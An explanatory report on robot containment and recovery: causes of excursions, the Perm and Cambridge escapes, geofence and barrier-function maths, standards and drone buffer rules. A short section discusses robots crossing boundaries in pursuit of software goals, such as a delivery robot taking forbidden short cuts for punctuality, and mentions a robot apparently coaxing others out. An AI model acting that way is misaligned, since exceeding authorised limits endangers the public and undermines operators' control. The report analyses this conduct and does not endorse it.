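# Keeping Robots on Their Authorised Site, and Recovering Those That Leave

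## What it means for a robot to leave its site

Mobile robots work in homes, gardens, hospitals and on public pavements, usually with nobody beside them. Each has an authorised site: a vacuum has the floors of one building, a mower has one lawn, and a delivery robot has the pavements of the districts its company serves. Occasionally a robot ends up somewhere else, such as in a road or under a hedge. Containment covers the methods of keeping a robot on its site, and recovery covers locating, securing, identifying and returning one that has left. The robots discussed here are embodied agents, meaning AI systems that sense and act in the physical world through a robot body.

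### The machines and their numbers

Sales figures are easier to find than counts of robots in use. The International Federation of Robotics (2026), an industry body, follows the ISO definition of a service robot as one that performs useful tasks for people or equipment. It reported sales of almost 34.2 million consumer service robots in 2025, up 37% on the year before (LiveNews.co.nz, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, 2026). The federation based that figure on a sample of 238 suppliers and did not scale it up to the whole industry, so the true total is presumably higher.

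Most of these machines are vacuums. IDC's *Global Home Cleaning Robot Market 2025* (2026) puts that year's shipments of cleaning robots at 32.72 million, of which nearly three-quarters, or about 24 million, were vacuums. IDC is a market-research firm and uses its own counting method. Mowers are far fewer, at around two million, but they are the fastest-growing category and the more interesting one here. Older robotic mowers depend on a boundary wire, a cable that the owner lays around the lawn and the mower detects as it approaches. Wire-free models use satellite positioning, cameras or laser ranging instead. Their boundary is a geofence, a line defined in coordinates or on a map and checked by software, with no physical barrier. Shipments of wire-free mowers rose 182.4% in 2025, to 1.32 million, or about two-thirds of all new robotic mowers, while shipments of wired mowers fell by about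 a tenth.

Starship Technologies' *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026) puts the company's fleet at more than 3,000 pavement delivery robots, which drive without active human supervision at some 300 locations in eight countries. Serve Robotics (2026), an American competitor, has deployed more than 2,000 robots, but an average of only 792, including its indoor hospital robots, made deliveries each day in the second quarter of 2026. Delivery fleet totals are therefore best read as upper limits on the number of robots in use on a given day.

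Even fewer humanoids are in private homes. The federation counted about 7,000 full-size humanoids sold in 2025, all intended for commercial and professional work, and noted that most applications remain specialised and often need a remote human operator. The best-documented home model is NEO, from the Norwegian-founded company 1X. Merritt (2026), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, describes a soft-bodied machine five and a half feet tall that can carry about 55 pounds, runs for four hours on a charge, and can unload a dishwasher or water plants. In a trial with a Wall Street Journal reporter, however, it did none of its tasks autonomously, and for complicated jobs a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset takes control. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, still thought in July that NEO needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday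 chores. 1X has built a factory with capacity for 10,000 units in its first year, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* (2026), and planned to deliver to its first private customers by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. Ingold (2026), in *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook*, reports that one competitor, Figure AI, put its third-generation humanoid into homes for early testing in late 2025, and that another, Unitree, already ships a home-capable model for $4,900.

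### Authorised area and excursion

A robot's authorised area is the set of places where that particular robot may be at a given time. Starship's robots cross roads more than 125,000 times a day, roughly forty crossings for each robot. A robot may be on the carriageway while it is crossing, but not if it is stalled there a minute later. The area also changes when a company changes where it offers its service. CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Serve extended its service to three more neighbourhoods with over 48,000 residents, which allowed its robots onto streets that had been out of bounds.

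A robot is on an excursion whenever it is outside its authorised area, whatever the cause and whoever is at fault. The definition deliberately covers both a robot vacuum in a thief's van and one that rolled out of the door. It excludes malfunctions inside the authorised area, however alarming. The OECD entry *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events*, a machine-written summary of news reports from 2026, describes humanoids losing control, thrashing and running into barriers. These malfunctions damaged property, but nothing in the entry indicates that a robot left the venue.

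### Five causes

Excursions have at least five distinct causes, and a control that deals well with one of them may do nothing about another.

The most familiar way for a robot to leave its site is through a fault or drift. A sensor misses an edge, a brake slips, or the robot's localisation (its estimate of its own position) becomes inaccurate. A safety margin, the distance before the boundary at which the robot must begin to stop or turn, helps when combined with a second sensor that does not share the first one's weakness, or with a solid fence. A geofence alone protects poorly against drift, because the software checks the boundary against the same position estimate that has drifted.

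When a robot leaves because a barrier is missing, the robot itself may be working properly. Someone has opened a gate or propped open a door that containment tacitly depended on. A geofence is the right control here because its coordinates don't change when a gate opens, though a switch on the gate that halts the robot would also work. Fewer things act as barriers to humanoids. A closed door contains a robot vacuum, but a humanoid with hands good enough to empty a dishwasher can probably work a door handle, so an unlocked door should not count as a barrier for it.

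A robot can also follow a planned route that ignores a limit. Its position estimate is correct and its motors follow the software's commands, but the route crosses an off-limits area, either because the limit was never added to the map or because the planning software allowed the robot to break it in favour of other goals. One example is a delivery robot that drove through a police scene, which better positioning would not have prevented. The useful controls are an up-to-date keep-out zone (a geofence the robot must not enter), a separate check between the planner and the wheels, and a supervisor (a person or service that monitors the robot remotely and may stop or redirect it).

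Someone who carries or steals the robot bypasses all of this. A remote stop, a command sent from a distance to end motion, does little to a robot whose wheels are not turning. The owner has to rely on tracking, marks that prove ownership, an alarm that responds to lifting, and immobilisation, which keeps the robot from moving again until an authorised party releases it. Immobilisation does not return the robot, but it may make the robot less worth stealing. The geofence is still of some use because it sets off an alarm when someone carries the robot across the boundary.

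The last cause is a hijacked or mistaken command. An intruder may take over the owner's control channel, as in the hijacking of Yarbo mowers, or an honest operator may select the wrong robot or type the wrong address. Checking the sender's identity stops the intruder but not the operator's mistake. A boundary check that runs on the robot itself, and that no remote command can switch off, addresses both. A lost-link timer, which stops a robot after a set time without contact from its supervisor, addresses neither, because the link is still working. This cause deserves more attention for a home humanoid that company staff routinely operate remotely than for a vacuum.

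### The chain that containment needs

Keeping a robot on its site, and recovering it when that fails, takes five steps in order. The system must locate the robot, compare its position with the boundary, stop it, report the event to someone, and get a person or vehicle there to retrieve it.

Each step depends on the output of the one before it, so one failure can make all the others useless. Suppose a mower's position estimate is three metres off, so that the mower is on the pavement while the software still places it on the grass. The other four steps are in working order, but the comparison finds no breach, so the brakes receive no command, the radio sends no alarm, and the owner's app shows the mower on the lawn. A failure at a later step does less damage but still leaves the job unfinished. A robot that stops correctly but cannot report, or reports to an inbox that nobody monitors, stays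 where it stopped until a passer-by does something about it.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the five links works 95% of the time and that the links fail independently. The whole chain then works with probability 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, so nearly one excursion in four goes wrong. If each link works 99% of the time, the probability rises to about 0.95. Real links are not independent, however. One battery commonly powers the positioning, the computer and the radio, so all three stop working when it fails.

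The longer a robot's departure goes unnoticed, the larger the area to search. A robot that moves at speed *v* for a time *t* before anyone notices may be anywhere within a distance *v* × *t* of where it left, and the search area grows with the square of that distance. Halving *t* cuts the area to a quarter.

### Perm, 2016

In June 2016 a robot belonging to Promobot, a company in Perm, Russia, ended up in the middle of a road. It was a white, vaguely humanoid machine on wheels, built to give directions and recite promotional slogans in places like shopping malls. NDTV quotes the company's co-founder, Oleg Kivokurtsev, as saying that the robot had been "learning automatic movement algorithms on the testing ground".

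According to the company's account, which Laughing Squid carries in translation, an engineer on the way to work opened the site gates and forgot to close them. The robot detected no obstacle, went out, and travelled fifty metres before its battery ran out and it stopped in the roadway. About 40 minutes passed before staff noticed, when the engineer saw the open gate and then the robot. Kivokurtsev told Digital Trends, in *Russian robot escapes from lab, disrupts traffic, causes chaos in the streets*, that there was a small traffic jam and that one person called the police. Keeshin (2016), in *Russian Robot Escapes Its Masters, Flees Straight Into Traffic*, describes a bystander's video in which a traffic officer stands guard until a man jogs out and wheels the robot back. Reported timings vary, and NDTV has the robot blocking traffic for about an hour before the battery died, which does not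 fit the company's account.

The cause was a missing barrier, and most of the chain was absent. Nothing in the company's account suggests that the robot compared its position with any boundary. Only the gate kept it on the site, and it treated an open gate as free floor. No supervisor stopped the robot; it stopped when its battery ran flat, which the company itself called lucky. The luck was limited, since a flat battery stops a robot wherever it is, in this case among cars. No alarm reached the staff. Only retrieval worked, because the robot was still within sight of the gate. With a full battery and a speed of, say, half a metre a second, it could have travelled 1.2 kilometres in 40 minutes.

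There is a real chance that the escape was staged. Keeshin reports that some Russians called it a publicity hoax, and Zipkin reports the same suspicion in *Brain Break*. Neither offers evidence beyond the motive, though the motive is a good one, since Promobot makes promotional robots and the robot's exit through an open gate brought the company worldwide coverage. If Promobot staged the escape, the episode still shows how a site that relies on one gate can lose a robot, but it is not evidence that this happens by accident.

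### Cambridge, 2022

*Robot vacuum cleaner escapes Cambridge hotel* (Tidman, January 2022) reports a less suspicious case at the Orchard Park Travelodge in Cambridge, England. A robot vacuum cleaning the reception area went out through the front door and kept going. Business Insider quotes the assistant manager as saying that the vacuums normally sense the lip at the entrance and turn around. Staff noticed it was missing after about 15 minutes, according to Government Technology's *How did a Roomba manage to escape a hotel*, and a cleaner tidying up outside found it under a hedge the next day.

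The Perm robot went through a gap that should have been closed. The Cambridge vacuum crossed an edge that normally stops vacuums of its kind, which points to a fault, although Government Technology notes that it is unclear whether the sensors missed the lip or something else interfered. Travelodge (2022) attributed the escape to a "technical glitch", but this is weak evidence of an engineering fault because it comes from a jokey press release, which also says that another of its vacuums took a wrong turn at Gatwick and ended up in Spain.

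Staff in Cambridge noticed sooner than staff in Perm but took far longer to get their robot back. A small machine under a hedge is hard to see, and this one evidently sent out no position that anyone could use. Without a position, staff cannot tell whether a robot has wandered off or been stolen, and the two call for quite different responses. Digital Trends' *Roomba fails in bold attempt at great escape from hotel* quotes a post whose writer could only guess that someone had probably taken the robot by then.

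### Error and purpose

Newspapers jokingly described both robots as fugitives, which obscures a distinction that matters for design. A robot leaves through error when it would have stayed had its sensors, map and barriers been in order. It leaves in pursuit of a goal when crossing the boundary serves its software's objective, so that it would cross even with its position and the boundary correctly registered. The goal can be as ordinary as punctuality. A delivery robot might take a forbidden short cut because its software rewards arriving on time, which the list of causes would class as a planned route that ignores a limit. In principle, one can test for the difference by repairing the fault or closing the gate and seeing whether the robot heads for another way out.

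Promobot claimed to have seen something like that. New East Digital Archive's *This freedom-loving robot keeps trying to escape a Russian lab* (2016) reports that the robot kept heading for the exit after extensive reprogramming. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a company already suspected of staging the first escape, and the article places that escape in July, although Keeshin had written about it on 17 June. Even if the report is accurate, the robot may simply have been repeating a route it learned in testing. People might also cite the video of Erbai, a small robot that appears to talk others into leaving a showroom.

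There is better evidence for excursions caused by error than for goal-driven ones, but it is still anecdotal. It comes largely from news stories and company statements, and no engineering investigation has been published for either the Perm or the Cambridge case. These sources cannot be used to estimate a rate, because an excursion goes unrecorded when, for example, a vacuum rolls onto a doorstep and its owner carries it back in. The shortage of reported goal-driven cases does not show that they are rare either, since nobody has the job of collecting them. Ingold finds it unclear which agency should receive and analyse reports of incidents with home robots under current American law, and proposes a scheme that would cover injuries, near misses and unexpected autonomous behaviour. Most excursions would fall into one of the last two categories. To distinguish error from purpose, a report would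 also need the robot's own log of where its software estimated it was and what route it was following.

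## How a geofence is drawn and enforced

The software that checks a geofence has to act before the robot reaches the boundary. Under the definition in *PCARNN–DCBF* (Yu and Scheidegger, 2025), the program predicts a breach while the vehicle is moving and intervenes to prevent it.

A geofence sets where a robot may operate. Obstacle avoidance keeps the robot from hitting things wherever it is, and lane keeping follows painted markings. A delivery robot three streets outside its district may still be avoiding every pedestrian and lamp post. Obstacle avoidance works from what the sensors detect nearby, while a geofence works from the robot's estimate of its own position, so a geofence boundary can run through the middle of an empty car park where there is nothing to detect.

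A physical fence needs no position estimate, still works when the robot's computer has crashed, and is visible to people. A geofence takes almost no effort to move, but it is only as reliable as the robot's position estimate, map and brakes.

Robotic mowers have already moved from boundary wires to satellite positioning. New Electronics' *Knowing their place!* reports that a single break in the wire made an early mower's whole system useless. Later models use real-time kinematic positioning, in which a fixed receiver sends corrections that reduce the error of satellite positioning to centimetres. They supplement it with dead reckoning, which estimates position from a known starting point, speed and heading. The article proposes the same combination for delivery robots. Its writer works for u-blox, a maker of positioning equipment, and gives no measurements of the combination's performance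 on a city street.

### Shapes and types

A keep-in fence surrounds the area where the robot must stay, and a keep-out fence surrounds an area it must not enter. A mower might have a keep-in fence around the lawn and keep-out fences around the pond and the flower bed. Designers usually draw both kinds as polygons, which are lists of corner points. Real sites often need polygons with inward corners, holes or several separate pieces. For a robot that follows a pavement, a corridor between two roughly parallel lines may be more convenient.

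Yu and Scheidegger also distinguish static fences, which stay where the designer drew them, from dynamic ones, which change with circumstances, as when roadworks or a police scene close a street. They cite a test in which an automated car received a broadcast message about a construction site and drove around it. A dynamic fence depends on someone entering the change promptly and on a working link to the robot.

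A robot must never cross a hard fence. A soft fence has a buffer zone in which the response gradually becomes stronger, so the robot might slow down at first and stop only if it moves further into the zone. Soft fences suit sites where a small overshoot does little harm, or where the position estimate is too uncertain to enforce an exact boundary.

Passive fences only issue a warning, while active fences brake or steer. A warning may be enough in a car, where a driver can respond. A robot with nobody beside it needs an active fence, or at least a supervisor who will see the warning in time. These properties are independent, and the fence around a police scene would be dynamic, hard and active.

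For an active fence, Yu and Scheidegger give control of the brakes only to a safety controller on board the vehicle. An outside service may send it a new fence or request a stop, but the controller checks each message before acting on it. A remote operator's instruction to drive across the boundary would have to pass the same check, so this arrangement also helps with the hijacked or mistaken commands described earlier.

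### Signed distance

Most fences of this kind are based on the signed distance, *d*(*p*), from the robot's position *p* to the nearest edge of the fence. This distance is positive inside the permitted area, negative outside it, and zero on the boundary.

A mower on a rectangular lawn 20 metres long and 10 metres wide is 18 metres from the left-hand end and 4 metres from the bottom edge. That puts it 2 metres from the right-hand end and 6 metres from the top edge. The nearest edge is 2 metres away, so *d* = 2. If the mower drives three metres to the right, it will be one metre beyond the edge, and *d* = −1. A keep-out fence reverses the signs. Where several fences apply, the software can use the smallest of their signed distances.

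The software can check whether the robot is inside the geofence by drawing a straight line from the robot to a point far away and counting how many of the geofence's edges the line crosses. An odd number means the robot is inside. This works for irregular shapes as well as rectangles.

The signed distance shrinks steadily as the robot approaches the edge, so the software can act before the robot crosses. Running only the inside-or-outside test would be simpler, but its result is the same one centimetre from the edge as it is ten metres from it. If the software stopped the robot only when that result changed, the robot would already have crossed and would still need some distance to stop.

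### How much room a robot needs to stop

The safety margin is the smallest signed distance at which the robot can begin to stop and still be guaranteed to stay inside. It is the sum of three distances, which are easiest to work out for a robot heading straight at the boundary.

The robot may be closer to the boundary than its software estimates, by as much as the position error *e*. It then keeps moving at speed *v* during the delay *t* between the measurement of its position and the moment the brakes take hold, which adds *vt*. Finally it brakes at a constant deceleration *a*. Stopping takes *v*/*a* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, so the braking distance is *v*²/(2*a*). The margin is therefore

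*m* = *e* + *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*).

The inputs below are illustrative and not based on any particular product, but the speed of 1.7 metres a second is close to Japan's 6 km/h limit for delivery robots on public roads and pavements, as reported by New Electronics.

| | Pavement robot | Robot at 20 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Position error *e* | 3 m | 3 m |
| Speed *v* | 1.7 m/s | 8.9 m/s |
| Delay *t* | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
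| Deceleration *a* | 1.5 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| Travel during the delay | 0.85 m | 4.5 m |
| Braking distance | 0.96 m | 13.3 m |
| Safety margin *m* | about 4.8 m | about 21 m |

Position error makes up more than 60% of the slow robot's margin, so better brakes would hardly help it. Braking distance is the largest part of the faster robot's margin. It grows with the square of the speed, so the obvious way to reduce it is to slow the robot down near the boundary.

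A 4.8-metre margin cannot fit on a pavement two metres wide, where no point is more than one metre from an edge. A robot that applied the rule literally would never move. Even when stationary, it could not confirm that it was on the pavement, because the position error alone is three metres.

The rule is too strict for a robot driving along the pavement, since only its sideways motion brings it closer to the kerb. Suppose the robot is in the middle of the pavement, 1 metre from the kerb, and veers towards the road at an angle of 10 degrees. It moves about 0.3 metres sideways during the delay and braking, which leaves 0.7 metres for position error and half the robot's width. If the robot is 0.6 metres wide, the position error has to stay below about 0.4 metres. Corrected satellite positioning can be this accurate under an open sky, but an ordinary estimate with an error of three metres is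 not. A coarse geofence can therefore keep a delivery robot in the right streets, but to stay off the road the robot needs a camera or laser scanner that detects the kerb directly.

The formula also depends on realistic inputs. The value of *e* should be close to the worst error the robot will meet, not the average. If wet leaves halve the robot's deceleration, its braking distance doubles. If the fence was drawn half a metre too far out on the map, *e* should include that half metre. Drone operators have to make similar allowances. *SORA risk assessment*, guidance from the Finnish transport agency Traficom, lists navigation accuracy, how closely the aircraft holds its path, map errors and delays as factors in sizing the permitted volume. No reasonable allowance covers a deliberately false position signal, because it can put the estimated position anywhere.

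### Control barrier functions

With a fixed margin, the robot drives normally until it is a set distance from the boundary, then brakes. On a small site, this causes many unnecessary stops. A control barrier function is a more gradual rule that limits how quickly the robot may close the remaining distance to the boundary.

In the discrete version the software checks the rule at regular steps. Let *h* be the signed distance. At every step the next value has to satisfy

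*h*(next) ≥ (1 − *γ*) × *h*(now),

where *γ* (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. With *γ* = 0.4, a robot five metres from the boundary must still be at least three metres away after one step, 1.8 metres after two and 1.08 metres after three. It may keep getting closer, but each step leaves it at least 60% of the distance it had, so it never reaches zero. If *γ* were 0 the robot could not approach the boundary at all, and larger values let it approach faster.

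The controller that Yu and Scheidegger built for cars applies this rule in a repeating cycle:

1. It takes the steering and acceleration command from the driver or planning software and predicts where the car will be in 0.3 seconds.
2. It computes the signed distance at that predicted position and compares it with the required value, which is (1 − *γ*) times the current distance or a small fixed margin, whichever is larger.
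3. If the prediction meets the requirement, the command goes through unchanged.
4. Otherwise the controller estimates how the predicted distance would change if the car steered slightly to either side or braked fully.
5. From those estimates it calculates the smallest change to the original command that would meet the requirement within the limits of the steering and brakes.
6. If the calculation has no solution, the car brakes as hard as it can.

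The first step makes its prediction with a standard physical model of a car and a small neural network that corrects the model's errors. The network is restricted so that the predicted acceleration remains a linear function of the steering and braking commands. This restriction makes the calculation in the fifth step quick and dependable, which a less restricted network would not guarantee.

In theory, the rule guarantees that a car which starts inside stays inside. The working controller gives a weaker guarantee. Its calculation may violate the requirement, at a heavy penalty, so that it can still return an answer when the prediction is slightly off. Yu and Scheidegger also acknowledge that they chose the 0.3-second preview by engineering judgement, without proving that a safe command will always exist at the next step.

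### What the simulated cars did

Yu and Scheidegger tested the controller in CARLA, a driving simulator, on an electric Audi and a petrol Lincoln. Without intervention, the Audi would have left the fenced area in 145 of its 397 test runs, and the Lincoln in 98 of its 258.

Their main measure, the containment score, is the F1 score multiplied by the share of correct interventions after which the car stayed inside the boundary. The F1 score is a standard measure of how well the controller intervenes when it should and refrains when it should not. A perfect controller has a containment score of 1. They also report the false positive rate, the share of safe cases in which the controller intervened anyway, and the median across all runs of the car's closest approach to the boundary.

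The best version for the Audi scored 0.935, with a false positive rate of 6.6% and a median closest approach of 0.47 metres. The best version for the Lincoln scored 0.922, with a false positive rate of 5.0% and a median closest approach of 0.36 metres. Larger networks scored no higher than 0.913 on the Lincoln.

If each run counts once, the Lincoln's figures correspond to eight needless interventions in the 160 safe runs and about four breaches in the 98 runs that needed an intervention. The score of 0.922 is not the share of cars that stayed inside. These results are good for a research prototype, but a 4% failure rate is far too high for a fence that a robot "must never" cross.

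The neural network only partly explains these results. A purely physical model with more careful steering geometry scored 0.896 on the Audi and 0.905 on the Lincoln under the same barrier rule, but it more often intervened when no intervention was needed, and it kept the cars about a metre from the boundary.

The choice of *γ* mattered more. On the Audi, raising it from 0.45 to 0.60 reduced the containment score from 0.935 to 0.803 and the median closest approach from 0.47 to 0.12 metres, while needless interventions became slightly rarer. This is consistent with the inequality, in which a larger *γ* permits a faster approach. Yu and Scheidegger describe low values as the permissive ones in their discussion, but their measurements show the opposite. An operator who followed the discussion and raised *γ* to tighten the fence would therefore loosen it.

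The most important result for small robots comes from tests in which the controller could brake but not steer. The barrier function did badly in these, scoring at most 0.624 on the Audi, while a much simpler check scored 0.816. The check predicts where the car would stop under full braking and intervenes if that point is more than half a metre outside the fence, so it is essentially the braking part of the safety margin, calculated by simulation. It caused more false alarms, at 13.7% against 9.3%.

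The short preview is a likely reason. With *γ* = 0.45 and a preview of 0.3 seconds, a car heading straight for the boundary triggers the barrier rule about 0.67 seconds before it would reach it. At 20 metres a second that leaves 13 metres, and stopping in that distance takes a deceleration of 15 m/s², well beyond what an ordinary car's brakes can achieve. Higher speeds make this worse, because braking distance grows with the square of speed while the trigger distance grows only in proportion to it. A car on an open test track can make up the difference by steering away. A robot on a pavement often has people or walls on the side it would need to steer towards, so it has to rely on stopping.

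At 1.7 metres a second, the rule triggers 1.1 metres from the boundary and the illustrative pavement robot needs 0.96 metres to brake, so it would stop in time if there were no delay. A half-second delay would add 0.85 metres and carry it over the boundary, so the designer of a slow robot would still need to include the delay in the prediction.

Tests on simulated cars are also limited evidence about small robots. Yu and Scheidegger gave the controller the car's exact position, so the position error *e* was zero, whereas for the pavement robot *e* was the largest part of the margin. A median closest approach of 0.47 metres gives little protection if the position estimate is off by three metres. They also kept only the test cases in which full braking could stop the car inside the fence, which excludes a robot that starts too close to the edge. Their physical model describes the grip of car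 tyres, so it has little bearing on a mower on a wet slope or a humanoid. They plan tests on a real vehicle in winter conditions.

*Safety-Augmented Operation of Mobile Robots Using Variable Structure Control* (Ghaffari and Hosseini Dastja, 2021) simulates a more suitable machine, a robot with two independently driven wheels that turns by running one faster than the other, as many small robots do. The controller measures only the distance to the boundary and corrects the rate of turn to keep the robot inside, even where its planned path leads out. This needs much less computing than a detailed model of the vehicle. But the design assumes that the robot always moves forwards and neglects wheel slip, which is a serious omission for any robot that works on grass.

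### A factory vehicle and thirty centimetres

Real hardware has errors and delays that simulations leave out. In *Analysing Ultra-Wide Band Positioning for Geofencing in a Safety Assurance Context*, Hodge, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) studied how a factory might keep driverless vehicles out of places where people are working. They tested two small purpose-built robots in an area eight metres square in a laboratory at the University of York.

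Satellite positioning works poorly indoors, so one indoor system used ultra-wideband radio. A tag on the robot sends out very short pulses, and four receivers at known positions record when each pulse arrives. The differences between the arrival times give the tag's position. A program on a laptop compares this position with a keep-out fence and sends a stop command over Wi-Fi when the robot reaches the fence.

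The manufacturer states that 98% of position readings are within 30 centimetres of the true value, so Hodge and colleagues put a virtual stop line 30 centimetres before the danger zone. This buffer allows for the position error *e*, but not for the delay or the braking.

In a test of nine set-ups, with 50 runs of each, the robot stopped before the danger zone every time in only two. In both, it moved at 0.093 metres a second, less than a tenth of walking pace, the tag transmitted about every 100 milliseconds, and no other demanding program was running on the robot. At three times that speed, the robot entered the zone at least once in every set-up. The slow robot also entered the zone when a data server was competing for its processor and when the tag transmitted every 200 milliseconds, although in one version of the 200-millisecond test it did so only once.

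At low speed, the extra distance a robot travels during a slower transmission cannot by itself explain the breaches. A robot moving at 0.093 metres a second takes more than three seconds to cover 30 centimetres, and waiting an extra 100 milliseconds for a signal adds less than one centimetre. Either the position estimates were worse or some stop commands arrived very late, but the stopping distances that Hodge and colleagues report are not enough to tell which.

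Position error also varied with location. In earlier measurements of the same make of tag, the median error was 23 centimetres in the middle of the covered area and 74 centimetres near a corner, where fewer receivers had a clear view. A danger zone in such a corner would need a much wider buffer than the manufacturer's figure suggests. Even if 98% of readings fall within 30 centimetres, a tag that transmits ten times a second produces a reading outside that limit every five seconds on average.

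Hodge and colleagues use the results to write a "safety contract", which states that if certain conditions hold, a component will provide a given property with a given confidence. Here the property is that the robot stops no more than 30 centimetres past the virtual line. The conditions are that the robot travels at no more than 0.093 metres a second, that the stopping software has priority on the processor, and that the tag transmits at slightly irregular intervals. The contract also requires a gap of at least 100 milliseconds between transmissions, but they presumably meant "at most", since the set-ups with longer gaps failed.

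Such contracts are useful because the parts of a geofence come from different suppliers. The maker of the tag can vouch for its timing but knows nothing about the factory. If each part has its own contract, the factory can replace a tag without retesting the whole system, as long as the new model meets the same terms.

The evidence for this contract is thin. Fifty runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the true failure rate is below about 6%. Hodge and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and calculate that a safety-critical use would need more than 16,000 runs of each set-up. They also left for later what the robots should do when the radio or the network fails.

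In Hodge and colleagues' design, unlike Yu and Scheidegger's, the program that decides when the robot should stop runs on a laptop. They sensibly chose this so that staff could update one map when the factory layout changes, instead of updating every vehicle. But the stop command then has to reach the robot over a wireless link. It should be possible to avoid this and still keep a single master map by sending copies to the robots and having each one check its own position against the map. The robot would still depend on the radio system for its position.

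### Standards for farm machines and mowers

Standards already exist for some outdoor machines. The most relevant here is ISO 18497-3, part of ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024). It covers systems that prevent "unintended excursions" of automated farm machines beyond the physical or virtual boundary of their autonomous operating zone.

The standard groups its design principles under boundary detection, operational limits, monitoring, and faults and failures. These correspond fairly well to the early links of the containment chain, where a machine has to detect the boundary, stay within its limits while it operates, and handle faults and failures. Manufacturers must also tell users about safe working practices and the remaining risks.

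The standard's scope is narrower than its title suggests. It does not apply to forestry or to operation on public roads. It also does not cover the design of the zone, so it does not help a farmer who draws the boundary in the wrong place. An annex comparing the standard with European machinery law lists stopping and uncontrolled movements among the subjects the standard does not cover. The standard leaves detailed methods of design and testing to other documents. A delivery robot company could borrow its structure but could not claim compliance for a robot on a city pavement.

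Robotic mowers have their own standard, IEC 60335-2-107, part of IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2017). It defines the working area as any defined area in which the machine can function automatically, and a "perimeter delimiter" as the device or devices that define its edge. The 2017 edition revised the construction requirements for both.

The definition of a perimeter delimiter gives only one example, a boundary wire that emits a signal. This made sense in 2017, before most new mowers were wire-free. The definition is broad enough to include a satellite receiver and a stored map, but a mower using these may be unable to tell a wrong position estimate from a right one, whereas it can detect when a wire's signal stops.

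The standard also defines stopping time as the time from the activation of a sensor, or the release of a manual control, until the machine or the part concerned comes to rest. This is useful for calculating a safety margin because it includes both the machine's reaction and its braking, but it does not include the age of the position reading. If a mower's receiver updates its position once a second, the mower may travel for most of a second before the stopping time begins.

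### Buffers and targets in drone rules

Aviation regulators quantify the chance that a drone will leave its permitted area, using the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). EASA's *AMC and GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) adopts SORA version 2.5 for the European Union. SORA's overall target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours.

The method divides space into nested zones. The flight geography is where the operator plans to fly the drone. A contingency volume surrounds it, and the two together form the operational volume. A ground risk buffer surrounds the operational volume, and beyond that is the adjacent area, which the drone should never enter. According to the UK CAA's *Operational volume ground risk buffer and adjacent area*, a British operator has to submit the inner zones as a polygon or as a centre point and radius, and explain how it worked out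 the size of the buffer.

UK CAA's *COR*, the British aviation authority's containment rules, limits the probability that a drone leaves its operational volume. This must be below one in 1,000 per flight hour at the low and medium levels of robustness, and below one in 10,000 at the high level. Operators can instead show that no single failure of a specified likelihood would take the drone outside that volume. If the drone leaves, they must end the flight immediately.

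The buffer must normally be at least as wide as the operational volume is high, so a drone with a 100-metre ceiling needs a 100-metre buffer. At the medium and high levels, no single failure may carry the drone beyond the buffer. An operator can meet this requirement with a tether or a separate system that ends the flight. The separate system addresses the weakness noted earlier, that several links in the containment chain often share one battery or position estimate.

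The figures are design assumptions, and some operators dispute them. For the low level, DCRO's *Probability of UAS Flyaway* (2025), a paper from Dutch drone operators, multiplies a one-in-1,000 chance that the drone leaves its volume by a one-in-ten chance that the system for ending the flight then fails. The result is a one-in-10,000 chance of a true flyaway. DroneXL's *DCRO* (2025) reports that the operators consider these probabilities too high and the resulting requirements too strict. They may be right, but they would also save money if regulators relaxed the requirements.

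Pavement robots could use the same approach, but with different numbers. If a fleet of 3,000 robots, about as many as Starship has, drove for ten hours a day and just met the target of one excursion per 1,000 hours, it would have 30 excursions a day. At one per 10,000 hours, it would have three. Whether that is acceptable depends on where the robots end up. A falling drone is dangerous almost anywhere there are people, but a slow robot in a neighbour's drive is only a nuisance, though it could cause a crash in a traffic lane.

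The buffer is harder to apply to street robots. A drone operator can often choose a site surrounded by empty fields, but on a street the dangerous area begins at the kerb. A delivery company could still separate the two boundaries in places by setting its keep-in fence well back from major roads, though it would then serve fewer addresses. Stopping a robot is also less drastic than ending a flight, although stopping it in the middle of a crossing creates other dangers.

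A numerical target would at least be testable. To show with 95% confidence that excursions are rarer than one per 1,000 hours, an operator needs about 3,000 hours of driving without one. A developer with two prototypes would need months to accumulate those hours, while a fleet of 3,000 robots would need one hour. But the operator would have to measure excursions independently of the robots' own position estimates, because a robot that drifts off its site without detecting it will record that it stayed on site.

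## How geofences fail when the position or the map is wrong

A robot can stop exactly where its software places the boundary and still end up in the road. Its position estimate may be wrong, or someone may have drawn the boundary in the wrong place or not updated it after the site changed. Even an accurately drawn boundary may not do what people wanted. A better receiver improves only the position estimate.

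### Satellite positioning among buildings

A satellite receiver measures how long signals take to arrive from at least four satellites, converts the times into distances, and calculates the position that fits them best. An ordinary receiver is usually accurate to within a few metres under an open sky, but the error can reach tens of metres between tall buildings.

Reflections cause much of this error. Suppose a building blocks the direct signal from a satellite 45 degrees above the horizon, and the receiver instead picks up the signal's reflection from a wall 15 metres away across the street. The reflected path is about 21 metres longer, so the receiver overestimates its distance to the satellite by that amount. Signals from other satellites reduce the resulting position error but don't remove it.

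Buildings also hide the satellites on either side of a street while leaving those along it in view, so the position estimate tends to be worse across the street than along it. Error across the street matters more for a delivery robot, because an error of ten metres can place the robot on the pavement when it is in a traffic lane, whereas the same error along the pavement makes it turn late.

Mowers get centimetre accuracy from corrections sent by a fixed receiver. These can remove errors that the receiver shares with the robot, such as those from the satellites' clocks and the atmosphere. They cannot remove an error caused by a signal reflecting off a wall beside the robot, because that reflection never reaches the receiver's antenna. A mower that is accurate in the middle of a lawn may therefore be less accurate next to the house.

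Indoors there is often no usable satellite signal, because the signal reaches the ground with a power of about 10⁻¹⁶ watts and a roof weakens it further. Indoor robots rely instead on cameras, laser scanners or radio receivers at known points. These also have weak spots, such as the corners in the York factory study.

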